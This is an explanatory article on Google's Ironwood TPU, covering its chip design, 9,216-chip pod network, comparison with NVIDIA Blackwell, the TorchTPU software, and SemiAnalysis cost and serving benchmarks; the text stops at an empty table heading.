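# Google's Ironwood TPU and the sale of TPUs to outside customers

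## How the Ironwood chip and its 9,216-chip pod work

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Google announced the first one in May 2016 and began renting TPUs to its cloud customers in 2018. For years, other companies could use TPUs only by renting them, but Google also supplies the seventh generation, Ironwood, as complete systems for other companies' data centers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that this move puts Google in direct competition with NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common hardware for AI.

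### Training, inference and memory

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means setting these weights. The chips run the model on a large batch of examples, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. In a big training job, thousands of chips work in step and exchange their adjustments after each round, so the job needs a lot of arithmetic and a fast network. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question.

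Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the weights again for every new token, and for a single user it performs only one multiplication and one addition with each weight, so reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory in the same package as the processor, and its bandwidth limits how quickly the model can generate text.

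*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the Google researchers' textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, illustrates the limit with a model of 200 billion weights at two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes. Split across 32 fourth-generation TPU chips, that is 12.5 gigabytes per chip, which each chip needs roughly 10 milliseconds to read at about 1.2 terabytes per second. No user can then receive more than about 100 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic. At Ironwood's bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second, the same calculation gives 1.7 milliseconds. Both times are lower bounds, since the chips must also read the stored context of each conversation and pass results to one another.

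### Launch dates and purpose

In April 2025, Google's *Ironwood* (2025) introduced the chip as the first TPU "designed specifically for inference". That August, at the chip design conference Hot Chips, Google engineers Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) described the hardware in detail in *Ironwood*. They presented the chip as also capable of large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model.

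Google Cloud customers could start using Ironwood in November 2025, but its formal release came four months later. On 6 November, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) wrote in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that general availability would come within weeks. On 25 November, Marini (2025) told cloud customers in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that the chip had arrived. However, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* list Ironwood as a preview product from 24 November 2025 and as generally available only from 31 March 2026.

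Despite its inference label, Ironwood is also a training chip. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) count it among five generations of training machines and leave out its predecessor, Trillium, as a chip focused on inference. Google has since announced an eighth generation with separate chips for training and inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this split as an acknowledgment that the hardware needs of training and inference have diverged.

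### Inside the chip

Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies, or pieces of silicon, in each chip. Each die has one TensorCore, two SparseCores and 96 gibibytes of HBM, giving the chip 192 gibibytes in total. The TensorCores do most of the arithmetic. Google first built SparseCores for the very large lookup tables in recommendation systems, but they now also handle part of the data exchange between chips while the TensorCores keep computing.

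The two dies do not share a memory space. JAX, Google's main programming framework for TPUs, lists each chip as two devices, so a machine with four chips shows up as eight devices. Two earlier generations, TPU v4 and v5p, let a programmer treat both cores as one large core with a common memory. According to Google Cloud's product documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the new arrangement makes the chip cheaper and more efficient to manufacture. But a program has to divide its data between the two dies and explicitly move data from one to the other. The link between the dies is six times as fast as one link of the network between chips, which makes this less of a drawback.

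The matrix multiply units do most of the computation in each TensorCore. Each of Ironwood's units is a 256-by-256 grid of cells, called a systolic array. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, and the weight stays there while the input values pass through. Suppose a cell holds the weight 2, and it receives an input of 3 from the left and a running total of 10 from the cell above. The cell multiplies 3 by 2, adds the result to 10 and passes 16 down, while the 3 moves to the next cell on the right. The cell below then does the same with its own weight, and so on down the column, so the total that leaves the bottom is the sum of 256 products.

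All 65,536 cells can do this in every clock cycle without writing intermediate results to memory. This is the main difference from a general-purpose processor. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that such a processor fetches its operands from registers or memory and stores the result for every calculation. But the grid is efficient only when full, and a matrix with fewer than 256 rows or columns leaves some cells multiplying padding.

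The cells' speed also depends on the number format. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its range, and a fraction, which sets its precision. Google's BF16 format uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The older FP16 format has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Google chose the wider exponent because it had found that neural networks need range more than precision. FP8 numbers have only eight bits, so they take up half the memory and bandwidth of BF16 numbers. Ironwood is the first TPU with hardware for FP8. Earlier generations could only emulate the format and gained no speed from it, which is why Google's documentation lists the same peak speed for them in FP8 and BF16.

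| | TPU v5p | Trillium (v6e) | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 compute per chip (teraflops) | 459 | 918 | 2,307 |
| Peak FP8 compute per chip (teraflops) | 459 | 918 | 4,614 |
| HBM capacity per chip (GiB) | 95 | 32 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 2,765 | 1,638 | 7,380 |
| Chips per pod | 8,960 | 256 | 9,216 |

A teraflop here is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and "peak" is the most the hardware could do in theory. The tenfold gain over TPU v5p that Vahdat and Lohmeyer advertised is a ratio of FP8 figures. A customer who trains in BF16 gets a fivefold gain at most.

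The memory rows matter more for inference. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for every conversation in a batch, so serving many users at once reduces the memory reading per user. Dividing peak BF16 compute by memory bandwidth gives the batch size at which arithmetic and reading take equally long, which is about 560 conversations for Trillium and 313 for Ironwood. Ironwood's number is the same in FP8, which doubles the arithmetic rate and halves the size of the weights. In smaller batches, the matrix units are partly idle while the chip reads memory. Ironwood therefore needs far fewer simultaneous users than Trillium to make good use of its matrix units, which partly justifies calling it an inference chip, although TPU v5p needed only about 166.

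### From one rack to a pod

Google assembles the chips into pods, the largest groups of TPUs linked by their own direct network, which Google calls the inter-chip interconnect (ICI). Each tray holds four chips, and each rack holds sixteen trays, or 64 chips, along with the host computers that feed them data. The network connects the 64 chips in a rack as a 4×4×4 cube.

Every chip has six ICI links, one for each neighbor: left and right, front and back, above and below. Each link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. The total for all six links in both directions is 1.2 terabytes per second, as listed in Google's specifications, or 9.6 terabits per second, as listed in its marketing material. A chip at the end of a row has no neighbor on one side, so its spare link connects to the chip at the opposite end. Rows in all three dimensions form loops this way, which makes the network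 a 3D torus. The loops shorten the routes. In a row of 16 chips, the farthest chip is eight steps away instead of fifteen. Each chip also contains a router that forwards traffic for others, so the network needs no separate packet switches. The drawback is that data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. With the full pod arranged as 16 by 24 by 24 chips, the longest route takes 32 steps.

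Inside the cube the links are electrical. Links that leave it are optical, and the number that a chip needs depends on its position:

| Position in the cube | Chips | Optical links per chip | Optical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Edge | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| Corner | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Whole cube | 64 | 1.5 on average | 96 |

The total matches what Google has published. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) lists 96 optical fibers, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces per rack. The rack's 64 chips have 384 link ends in total. The copper cables and traces use two ends each, or 288, which leaves 96 for the fibers.

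The fibers run to optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to send light from one fiber into another. Each switch works like a patch panel that software can rewire in milliseconds, and it does not read the data or convert it to an electrical signal. When a job needs one cube, the switches connect each face of the cube to the opposite face, which closes the torus. When a job needs two, they connect the top of each cube to the bottom of the other, which forms a torus of 4 by 4 by 8 chips. The two racks can stand anywhere in the data center.

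A full pod has 144 cubes with 96 fibers each, so it needs 13,824 switch ports. Patel and colleagues assume that each switch has 144 inputs and 144 outputs, or 288 ports, which gives 48 switches. The wiring of a single cube gives the same number. A cube has three pairs of opposite faces, with 16 links on each face, and links from opposite faces have to meet at the same switch, so every cube connects to 3 × 16 = 48 switches. Each switch serves one position on one pair of faces for all 144 cubes.

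### Pod totals and power

Google's headline numbers for the pod are the chip's specifications multiplied by the number of chips, rather than measurements. With 9,216 chips, 4,614 teraflops per chip gives 42.5 exaflops (an exaflop is a million teraflops), and 192 gigabytes of memory per chip gives 1.77 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

Google's comparison of the pod with El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, has little meaning because the two machines do different work and their exaflops figures use different number formats. Google claimed more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, which is rated at 1.7 exaflops. As Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* pointed out, El Capitan's figure is in FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific computing, while Google's is in FP8.

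Google describes the 1.77 petabytes as shared memory, in the sense that chips can exchange data directly over ICI without going through the host computers. A chip reads its own HBM at 7,380 gigabytes per second, but it can receive at most 600 gigabytes per second from other chips over all six of its links combined. Programs therefore run well when most of the data each chip uses is in its own memory.

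Google has put the pod's power at nearly 10 megawatts, which is just under 1.1 kilowatts for each of its 9,216 chips. *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?*, an independent analysis from xpu.pub, concluded from the same division that each chip requires about 1 kilowatt. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives roughly 600 watts per chip. At that rate the chips would draw about 5.5 megawatts, and hosts, networking and perhaps cooling would have to account for the rest. The higher figure is safer to treat as each chip's share of the pod's power than as the draw of the chip itself.

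Google also claims that Ironwood delivers twice the performance per watt of Trillium. ServeTheHome said in *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) that it was unclear whether the comparison used the same number format for both chips. The efficiency chart in Google's April announcement uses peak FP8 operations per watt. If the claim uses that measure and counts Trillium at the 918 teraflops listed in the documentation, the two chips do about the same amount of BF16 arithmetic per watt, and the whole gain comes from FP8.

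Large training jobs create another power problem. The chips work and pause in step, so consumption can swing by megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy reported that Ironwood has hardware and software features to smooth these swings.

### Faults, and why jobs use only part of a pod

A customer's job normally runs on a slice, the part of a pod that Google assigns to it, mainly because something in a full pod is usually broken. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, one for every four chips, and Jouppi and colleagues identify these hosts as the main threat to availability. If each host worked 99.9 percent of the time and hosts failed independently, all 512 hosts behind a 2,048-chip slice would be working at once about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for all the hosts in a full pod.

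When a cube fails, software directs the optical switches to bypass it and connect a spare, and the job resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Any cube can replace any other, so Google does not need to keep spares next to particular racks. The need for spares also explains the pod's odd size. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each, a popular size according to Jouppi and colleagues, occupy 8,192 chips, or 128 cubes. The remaining 1,024 chips provide 16 spare cubes. If only an optical link or a switch fails, the network can route traffic around the fault and the slice keeps running, though more slowly.

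A slightly defective chip may keep running but return wrong results without any error message, which can spoil a training run. Ironwood therefore repeats a random sample of its vector operations during idle moments and compares the results. Jouppi and colleagues report that this check has found defective chips in Google's production fleet that every other screening method had missed.

In November 2025 Patel and colleagues found that Google supported slices of 4 to 2,048 chips. The current documentation allows up to 9,216 if each side of a large slice is a multiple of four chips, but the largest common shape it lists still has 2,048. *Plan TPUs in GKE*, a guide to Google Cloud's cluster management service, also gives a maximum of 2,048 for the service's automated mode. A customer who took all 9,216 chips as one slice would have no spare cube in the pod, so a single failed rack would break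 the torus.

Many jobs don't need so many chips. One cube has about 12 terabytes of HBM, enough to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model in FP8 several times over. Pretraining is the exception, and *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes a full pod working on it as a single processor. Larger jobs can combine slices from one or more pods over the ordinary data center network. That network gives each chip 100 gigabits per second, roughly a fiftieth of what ICI carries in one direction, so programmers try to keep most of the traffic inside a slice. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several TPU v5p pods in more than one data center, and the training made useful progress for 93 percent of the running time.

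## Ironwood's specifications against NVIDIA's Blackwell

NVIDIA sells its Blackwell GPUs in two main forms. The B200 and B300 come on boards of eight, and the GB200 and GB300 come in racks of 72, called NVL72, with NVIDIA's Grace processors. NVIDIA mostly publishes totals for a whole board or rack, so most of its figures in the table below are those totals divided by the number of GPUs.

NVIDIA quotes both sparse and dense figures for compute. A sparse figure assumes that some of the model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip those multiplications. A dense figure counts every multiplication, as Google's figures for Ironwood do. NVIDIA lists 72 petaflops of FP8 for a board of eight B200s (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops), or 9 per GPU. According to a footnote, this is the sparse figure, and the dense one is half that, or 4.5 per GPU.

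| Per chip | Ironwood | B200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 compute, dense (petaflops) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| FP8 compute, sparse (petaflops) | – | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| FP4 compute, dense (petaflops) | no native FP4 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| FP4 compute, sparse (petaflops) | – | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| HBM capacity, with nominal size in brackets (GB) | 192 | 180 (192) | 186 (192) | 278 (288) |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 7.4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
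| Link bandwidth, both directions (TB/s) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Directly linked chips | 9,216 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| First available | November 2025 | about late 2024 | about late 2024 | 2025 |

The GB300 has the same FP8 speed as the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, but its published figures are easy to misread. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 720 petaflops sparse and 360 dense for a GB200 rack, while NVIDIA lists only the 720 for a GB300 rack. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives a dense figure of 4.5 petaflops for the B200 and a sparse figure of 10 for the B300, which makes the speed appear to double.

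Ironwood's dense FP8 throughput is 8 percent below the GB200's and 3 percent above the B200's. Its memory bandwidth is 8 percent below that of all three NVIDIA chips. Its memory capacity is about the same as the B200's and GB200's. Small differences in that row mean little, because Google counts in gibibytes, which are 7 percent larger than gigabytes, and NVIDIA's lower figures count only usable memory. The GB300 has 50 percent more memory, which leaves more room for large models and long conversations. According to Patel and colleagues, Ironwood became generally available a year after Blackwell.

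The largest gap is in 4-bit arithmetic (FP4). Ironwood's peak speed is no higher in FP4 than in FP8, so the GB200's FP4 peak is about twice Ironwood's and the GB300's is more than three times Ironwood's. However, using fewer bits can make a model's answers worse. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) therefore treats FP8 against FP8 as the fair comparison, while accepting that NVIDIA leads for customers who use FP4.

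Link bandwidth causes the most confusion over units, because Google quotes it in both terabytes and terabits, which are eight times smaller. DatacenterDynamics wrote "1.2Tbps" for the links and "7.4Tbps" for the memory, which understates both by a factor of eight. Ironwood's links carry 9.6 terabits per second, or 1.2 terabytes, while NVIDIA's NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes, 50 percent more. Comparing 9.6 with 1.8 without converting the units would wrongly give Ironwood a fivefold lead.

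### El Capitan, racks and pods

Google's comparison with El Capitan sets Ironwood's FP8 speed against the supercomputer's FP64 speed. Five GB200 racks would also beat El Capitan on that basis, with 1.8 exaflops of dense FP8 against its 1.74 exaflops of FP64. In FP64, the arithmetic that scientists use El Capitan for, the five racks together have less than 1 percent of its speed, because NVIDIA lists 2,880 teraflops per rack.

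A full Ironwood pod has 118 times the dense FP8 compute of an NVIDIA GB200 rack, but it also has 128 times as many chips. The useful differences are how many chips each system connects on its fast direct network and how quickly data crosses that network.

In a GB200 rack, every GPU connects to switches that reach any other GPU in one hop. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second and receive data at the same rate, even when communicating with only one other GPU. An Ironwood chip divides its 600 gigabytes per second among six neighbors, and data can take up to 16 hops to reach another chip in a 1,024-chip slice and up to 32 in a full pod.

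Those steps matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks, or experts. When the experts sit on different chips, every chip has to exchange data with many others. SemiAnalysis attributes the GB200 rack's strength in serving such models to its one-hop network. Google has also moved away from the torus in its new inference chip, TPU 8i, whose network needs about 7 hops at a size where the torus needs 16.

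Still, fewer hops do not guarantee a faster message. Ibarra and colleagues say that in their tests, unpublished as of September 2026, the torus often had lower latency than NVIDIA's switches for small messages between experts.

The comparison also depends on job size. A job that fits in 72 GPUs gets faster links and shorter routes on NVIDIA's system. A larger job has to cross between racks, where each GB200 has a 400-gigabit network connection, one eighteenth as fast as its NVLink connection in one direction. The GB300 doubles the network speed. A TPU job of 1,000 or 2,000 chips stays on ICI, so Google's larger domain helps most with big training runs and models too large for one rack.

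### Clock speeds and matrix shapes

A chip's peak FLOPs figure is the number of operations per clock cycle multiplied by the clock speed, so it depends on which speed the manufacturer picks. NVIDIA's and AMD's chips continuously adjust their clock speeds to stay within power and heat limits. Patel and colleagues argue that both companies calculate peak FLOPs from the highest speed a chip can reach, even if it reaches that speed only briefly. They say Google had less reason to inflate its numbers because it built TPUs mainly for its own use.

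The evidence comes from tests that use large matrix multiplications chosen to maximize throughput. NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, reached about 80 percent of its peak, and Blackwell reached between 70 and 80 percent. Real workloads would reach a smaller share. NVIDIA does not appear to have answered this argument publicly.

The tests show that Blackwell's peak is optimistic, but they do not show how far Ironwood falls short of its own. If a GB200 sustains 75 percent of its dense FP8 peak, it delivers 3.75 petaflops, and Ironwood needs to sustain 81 percent to match it. Patel and colleagues believe that TPUs can achieve higher model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak spent on a model's useful arithmetic. They use 30 percent as a rule of thumb for training on NVIDIA GPUs. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), says Google has since reported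 up to 52 percent in a training test of Qwen3-8B. That is Google's best result on a small model, and utilization varies too much between workloads for the two percentages to show whether Patel and colleagues are right.

Ironwood's 256-by-256 systolic arrays waste cells on padding when a matrix is too small to fill them. This affects attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention runs in parallel parts called heads, and each head works with vectors whose length is called the head dimension. In both of attention's main multiplications, one side of the matrix has this length. A head dimension of 128 therefore fills only half the cells, which caps those multiplications at 50 percent of peak. A dimension of 64 caps them at 25 percent.

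These are common sizes. Llama 3 8B has a head dimension of 128, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss has 64. DeepSeek's models use 192 for part of the calculation, which gives at most 75 percent by the same arithmetic. GPUs work on much smaller tiles, so Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a dimension of 64 causes almost no loss of performance on a B200.

The penalty applies only to attention. If attention makes up 10 percent of a model's arithmetic and everything else runs at full speed, a 50 percent cap lengthens the computation by 10 percent and a 25 percent cap by 30 percent. The penalty should also matter less during decode, when the arrays are often waiting for memory. In *TorchTPU*, Google engineers Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) also recommend changing models with a head dimension of 64 to 128 or 256. A company designing a new model can do this, but a customer serving an existing one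 has to accept the slowdown or find a kernel that packs the data more tightly.

### Software: from CUDA to TorchTPU

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. Most AI developers never write kernels; they write models in a framework, usually PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them. On NVIDIA GPUs, these kernels run on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Patel and colleagues attribute much of NVIDIA's advantage in practice to CUDA and the many open-source libraries built on it, which let ordinary workloads run efficiently without special effort.

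Google built its TPU software around JAX and a compiler called XLA. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which is called eager mode and makes errors easy to trace. With JAX, XLA usually compiles a whole sequence of operations into one TPU program before any of them run. This lets XLA overlap arithmetic with communication between chips, but a change in input size can force it to compile again.

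PyTorch/XLA, from 2020, was one of Google's two earlier attempts to bring PyTorch models to TPUs. It collected operations and compiled them later. It had no eager mode, took a long time to compile and required developers to change their code. Some research teams at Meta used it heavily, but Patel and colleagues report that Meta canceled its TPU contracts in 2023 because the software had not caught on more widely.

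The later attempt, TorchAX, translated each PyTorch operation into JAX. Google used it in vLLM, one of the two main open-source programs for serving models. Google's team wrote on the vLLM blog that PyTorch models would run without code changes, but Patel and colleagues doubted this because vLLM supported so few models on TPUs. The developers of SGLang, the other main serving program, wrote a separate version in JAX instead. LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) called JAX "the clear choice" for maximum performance.

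TorchTPU removes the translation into JAX and makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. In the simplest case, a developer changes "cuda" to "tpu". The program can then run eagerly, or PyTorch can capture it as a graph and pass it to XLA, which is still the compiler. One eager mode combines operations into larger pieces as the program runs. Basile and colleagues report that this is 50 to 100 percent faster than running them one by one, and sometimes more. Unlike PyTorch/XLA, TorchTPU also accepts programs in which one process does slightly different work from the others, such as writing logs.

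Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open source on 20 October 2026. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, reported that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face ran on it without modification, and that some of Google Cloud's largest customers already used it in production. It is still in active development, and in late October Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026) listed it as version 0.2.0. Versions of vLLM and SGLang that use TorchTPU are also available. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that most models no longer need a JAX port.

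Getting a model to run on TPUs is easier than getting it to run fast. Simpson acknowledged that changing the device name does not bring peak performance, because the model's tensor shapes and the way it is split among chips may suit GPUs better. Fast inference still depends on hand-written kernels, especially for attention and expert routing. Engineers usually write them in Pallas, Google's kernel language for TPUs. For example, an earlier vLLM kernel sorted tokens by expert before processing them, and TPUs are slow at sorting. A Google engineer reported that a new kernel without the sort ran three to four times as fast.

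Small choices inside a kernel can matter just as much. Ibarra and colleagues describe an attention kernel that left too little on-chip memory for fetching data in advance. Reducing the size of one block raised decode throughput by almost half for a small model on the same chip. They expect most existing Pallas kernels to carry over to TorchTPU with some adaptation. But models whose shapes don't fit the arrays well need new kernels before they can compete with GPUs, while well-matched models need only weeks of tuning.

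### NVIDIA's claim to be a generation ahead

In November 2025, as interest in TPUs grew, NVIDIA said publicly that it was a generation ahead of the industry. It also said its GPUs were more versatile than chips built for particular AI frameworks or functions.

The first claim held for Blackwell's earlier release, its FP4 support and the GB300's memory. It did not hold for FP8 performance, where a Blackwell GPU released a year before Ironwood leads by only 8 percent on paper. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, widens the gap. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for Rubin are 17.5 petaflops of dense FP8, nearly four times Ironwood's, and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly three times Ironwood's. The company says production is ramping up. But Rubin is contemporary with Google's eighth-generation TPUs, one of which, TPU 8i, has native FP4 support and twice Ironwood's link bandwidth.

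NVIDIA has a better case on versatility. Its GPUs handle a wider range of matrix shapes efficiently, and most open-source AI software supports them first. TorchTPU has reduced the software advantage, but the advantage in matrix shapes remains. NVIDIA's own hardware has become less versatile outside AI, since a GB300 rack has only 100 teraflops of FP64, down from 2,880 in a GB200 rack. Versatility also matters more to some customers than others. Anthropic, which Patel and colleagues say employs former Google compiler experts, can write kernels for the few models it runs, while a small company serving many different open models depends on existing software support.

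## What SemiAnalysis's cost model and benchmark found

Neither Google nor NVIDIA publishes what its largest customers pay. Much of the public evidence on cost therefore comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry to investors. Its cost model, which Patel and colleagues presented in November 2025, estimates the cost of a unit of training arithmetic. Its serving test, which Ibarra and colleagues published in September 2026, measured how fast Ironwood runs one language model and used the firm's cost estimates to convert those speeds into estimated dollars per million tokens.

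SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. Patel and colleagues wrote that its clients had heard about Google's plans to sell TPUs before the plans became public, and gave a sales address for readers who wanted the same service.

### The cost model

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is what a company pays for a chip's hardware, power, hosting and financing, usually expressed per chip-hour. For example, Patel and colleagues value 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Spread over five years, that is $0.57 per chip-hour before power, hosting and interest. A company that rents chips pays the rental price instead of these costs, and that price includes the cloud provider's profit.

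SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood's total cost of ownership for Google itself is about 44 percent below that of NVIDIA's GB200. The difference comes mainly from profit margins. Google buys the chips through Broadcom, which helps design them and earns a high margin on the silicon, whereas NVIDIA charges about four times the production cost for the whole system, including processors, switches and cables. A customer who rents from Google also pays Google's margin, which reduces the estimated advantage to at most 30 percent against the GB200 and about 41 percent against the GB300.

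Hourly cost is only half of the calculation, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Dividing by MFU, the useful share of peak FLOPs, gives the cost of the work actually done:

cost per effective petaflop-hour = hourly cost ÷ (peak petaflops × MFU)

Patel and colleagues applied this to Anthropic, which they estimate pays Google $1.60 per chip-hour to rent Ironwood. They assumed that Anthropic reaches 40 percent MFU on Ironwood, compared with 30 percent for a GB300.

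| | Hourly cost | Peak FP8 petaflops | MFU | Cost per effective petaflop-hour | Compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $2.71 | 5.0 | 30% | $1.81 | – |
| Ironwood, as assumed | $1.60 | 4.614 | 40% | $0.87 | 52% lower |
| Ironwood, same MFU as GB300 | $1.60 | 4.614 | 30% | $1.16 | 36% lower |
| Ironwood, break-even | $1.60 | 4.614 | 19% | $1.83 | about equal |

The $2.71 is inferred from the published ratio, which puts $1.60 at 41 percent below the GB300's cost ($1.60 ÷ 0.59). Both MFU values are assumptions, and they are not quite comparable. The 30 percent is a rule of thumb for NVIDIA GPUs in general, while the 40 percent is for a team with unusually good engineers, who could presumably also tune GPUs better than average. If Anthropic reached the same MFU on both chips, the advantage would depend only on the prices and peak speeds, and would still be large, at 36 percent.

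The prices are also uncertain. Patel and colleagues put $1.60 per chip-hour at the low end of the range they had heard for outside customers, because Anthropic orders in huge volumes and helps Google improve its software. They valued Anthropic's rental contract at $42 billion, but that is the cost of 600,000 chips for five years at $1.60 per chip-hour, so it is hardly independent support for the price. At equal MFU, a customer would break even with the GB300 at about $2.50 per chip-hour.

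SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, a page of results from its benchmark, lists a cost of $2.31 per hour for a large cloud company that owns its NVIDIA GB300s. This figure may have a different basis from the $2.71. Replacing $2.71 with $2.31 in the formula, while keeping Ironwood at $1.60, reduces Ironwood's advantage at equal MFU from 36 to 25 percent.

The same method applies to memory bandwidth, the main limit during decode. Each terabyte per second of bandwidth costs about $0.22 per hour on Ironwood, at $1.60 per hour for the chip, compared with $0.34 on a GB300 at $2.71. Patel and colleagues add that TPUs use a larger share of their bandwidth than GPUs do when they read blocks of 16 to 64 megabytes, about the size of one expert in one layer.

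### The serving test

InferenceX is SemiAnalysis's benchmark for the speed and cost of serving AI models. It runs recent open models on more than 15 kinds of chips. Companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have donated over $50 million of hardware for it, according to *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙's article on an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel.

When a chip serves more users at once, it produces more tokens in total, but each user receives them more slowly. InferenceX therefore measures each system at many levels of load and plots total output, or cost, against the speed each user sees. Which chip performs better can depend on that speed.

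For the September preview, Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood with the B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model, with all three chips running it in FP8. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The test left out two techniques that large providers often use:

- **Speculative decoding.** A small, cheap model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Checking five tokens costs little more than generating one, because the chip reads the weights only once.
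- **Disaggregated serving.** Prefill and decode run on separate groups of chips, and the operator can tune each group for its own task. In this test, the same chips did both.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Total tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
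| Average wait for the first token at that load (seconds) | 5.41 | 3.75 | 2.40 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

The token counts include input tokens, which make up about eight ninths of the total. This is why the costs look so low next to the prices AI companies charge for output.

At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood cost 19 percent less per token than the B200 and 34 percent less than the B300, because its lower hourly cost outweighed its lower speed. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost at $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300, and the published results imply about $1.21 for an Ironwood chip that a customer buys. Dividing these hourly costs by the costs per token shows that Ironwood processed roughly 14 percent fewer tokens per second than the B200 and 18 percent fewer than the B300.

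The widely quoted figure of "up to 50%" better performance per dollar comes from the busiest setting, with 256 requests in progress and each user receiving about 20 tokens per second. In this setting, Ironwood was about 5 percent faster than both the B200 and B300 GPUs, and delivered 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96 percent more than the B300. But users waited longer for an answer to begin, more than twice as long as on the B300. This delay matters for a chatbot, though hardly for processing documents overnight. At a median response time of 20 seconds, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 in tokens per dollar was only 8 percent, and at around 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper.

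These results apply to a company that buys TPUs. For Google, whose cost Ibarra and colleagues put at $1.03 per hour, the TPU's advantage at the busiest setting rises to 77 percent over the B200 and 130 percent over the B300. A company that rents TPUs at $1.60 per hour would pay about $0.24 per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user, more than the cost with an owned B200. Renting a B200 would also cost more than owning one, so this is not a fair comparison of rentals, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the hourly costs, which SemiAnalysis estimated rather than measured.

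### Where Ironwood lost, and the tests that followed

In September, NVIDIA's chips still led when they ran the model in FP4, a format Ironwood lacks, though this reduced the quality of the answers somewhat. Ironwood also lost to the GB300 NVL72 rack when the rack used disaggregated serving, which runs prefill and decode on separate chips. Google had long used that technique for its own Gemini models, but its software for outside customers did not yet have an optimized version, so Ironwood ran both steps on the same chips. The two systems were close in performance per dollar at short and long response times, but the GB300 led by about 30 percent in between. Ibarra and colleagues based this comparison at least partly on Google's internal cost, so TPUs would have been further behind for an outside buyer.

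They predicted that the gap would close within a few months. In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported results with disaggregated serving on AgentX, a harder test that SemiAnalysis had introduced in August. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the test as an open-source benchmark of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens. An agent works through many turns, and most of its context repeats from one turn to the next, so a server can save a lot of work by storing earlier results.

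| Model | Weights | Ironwood's result in tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
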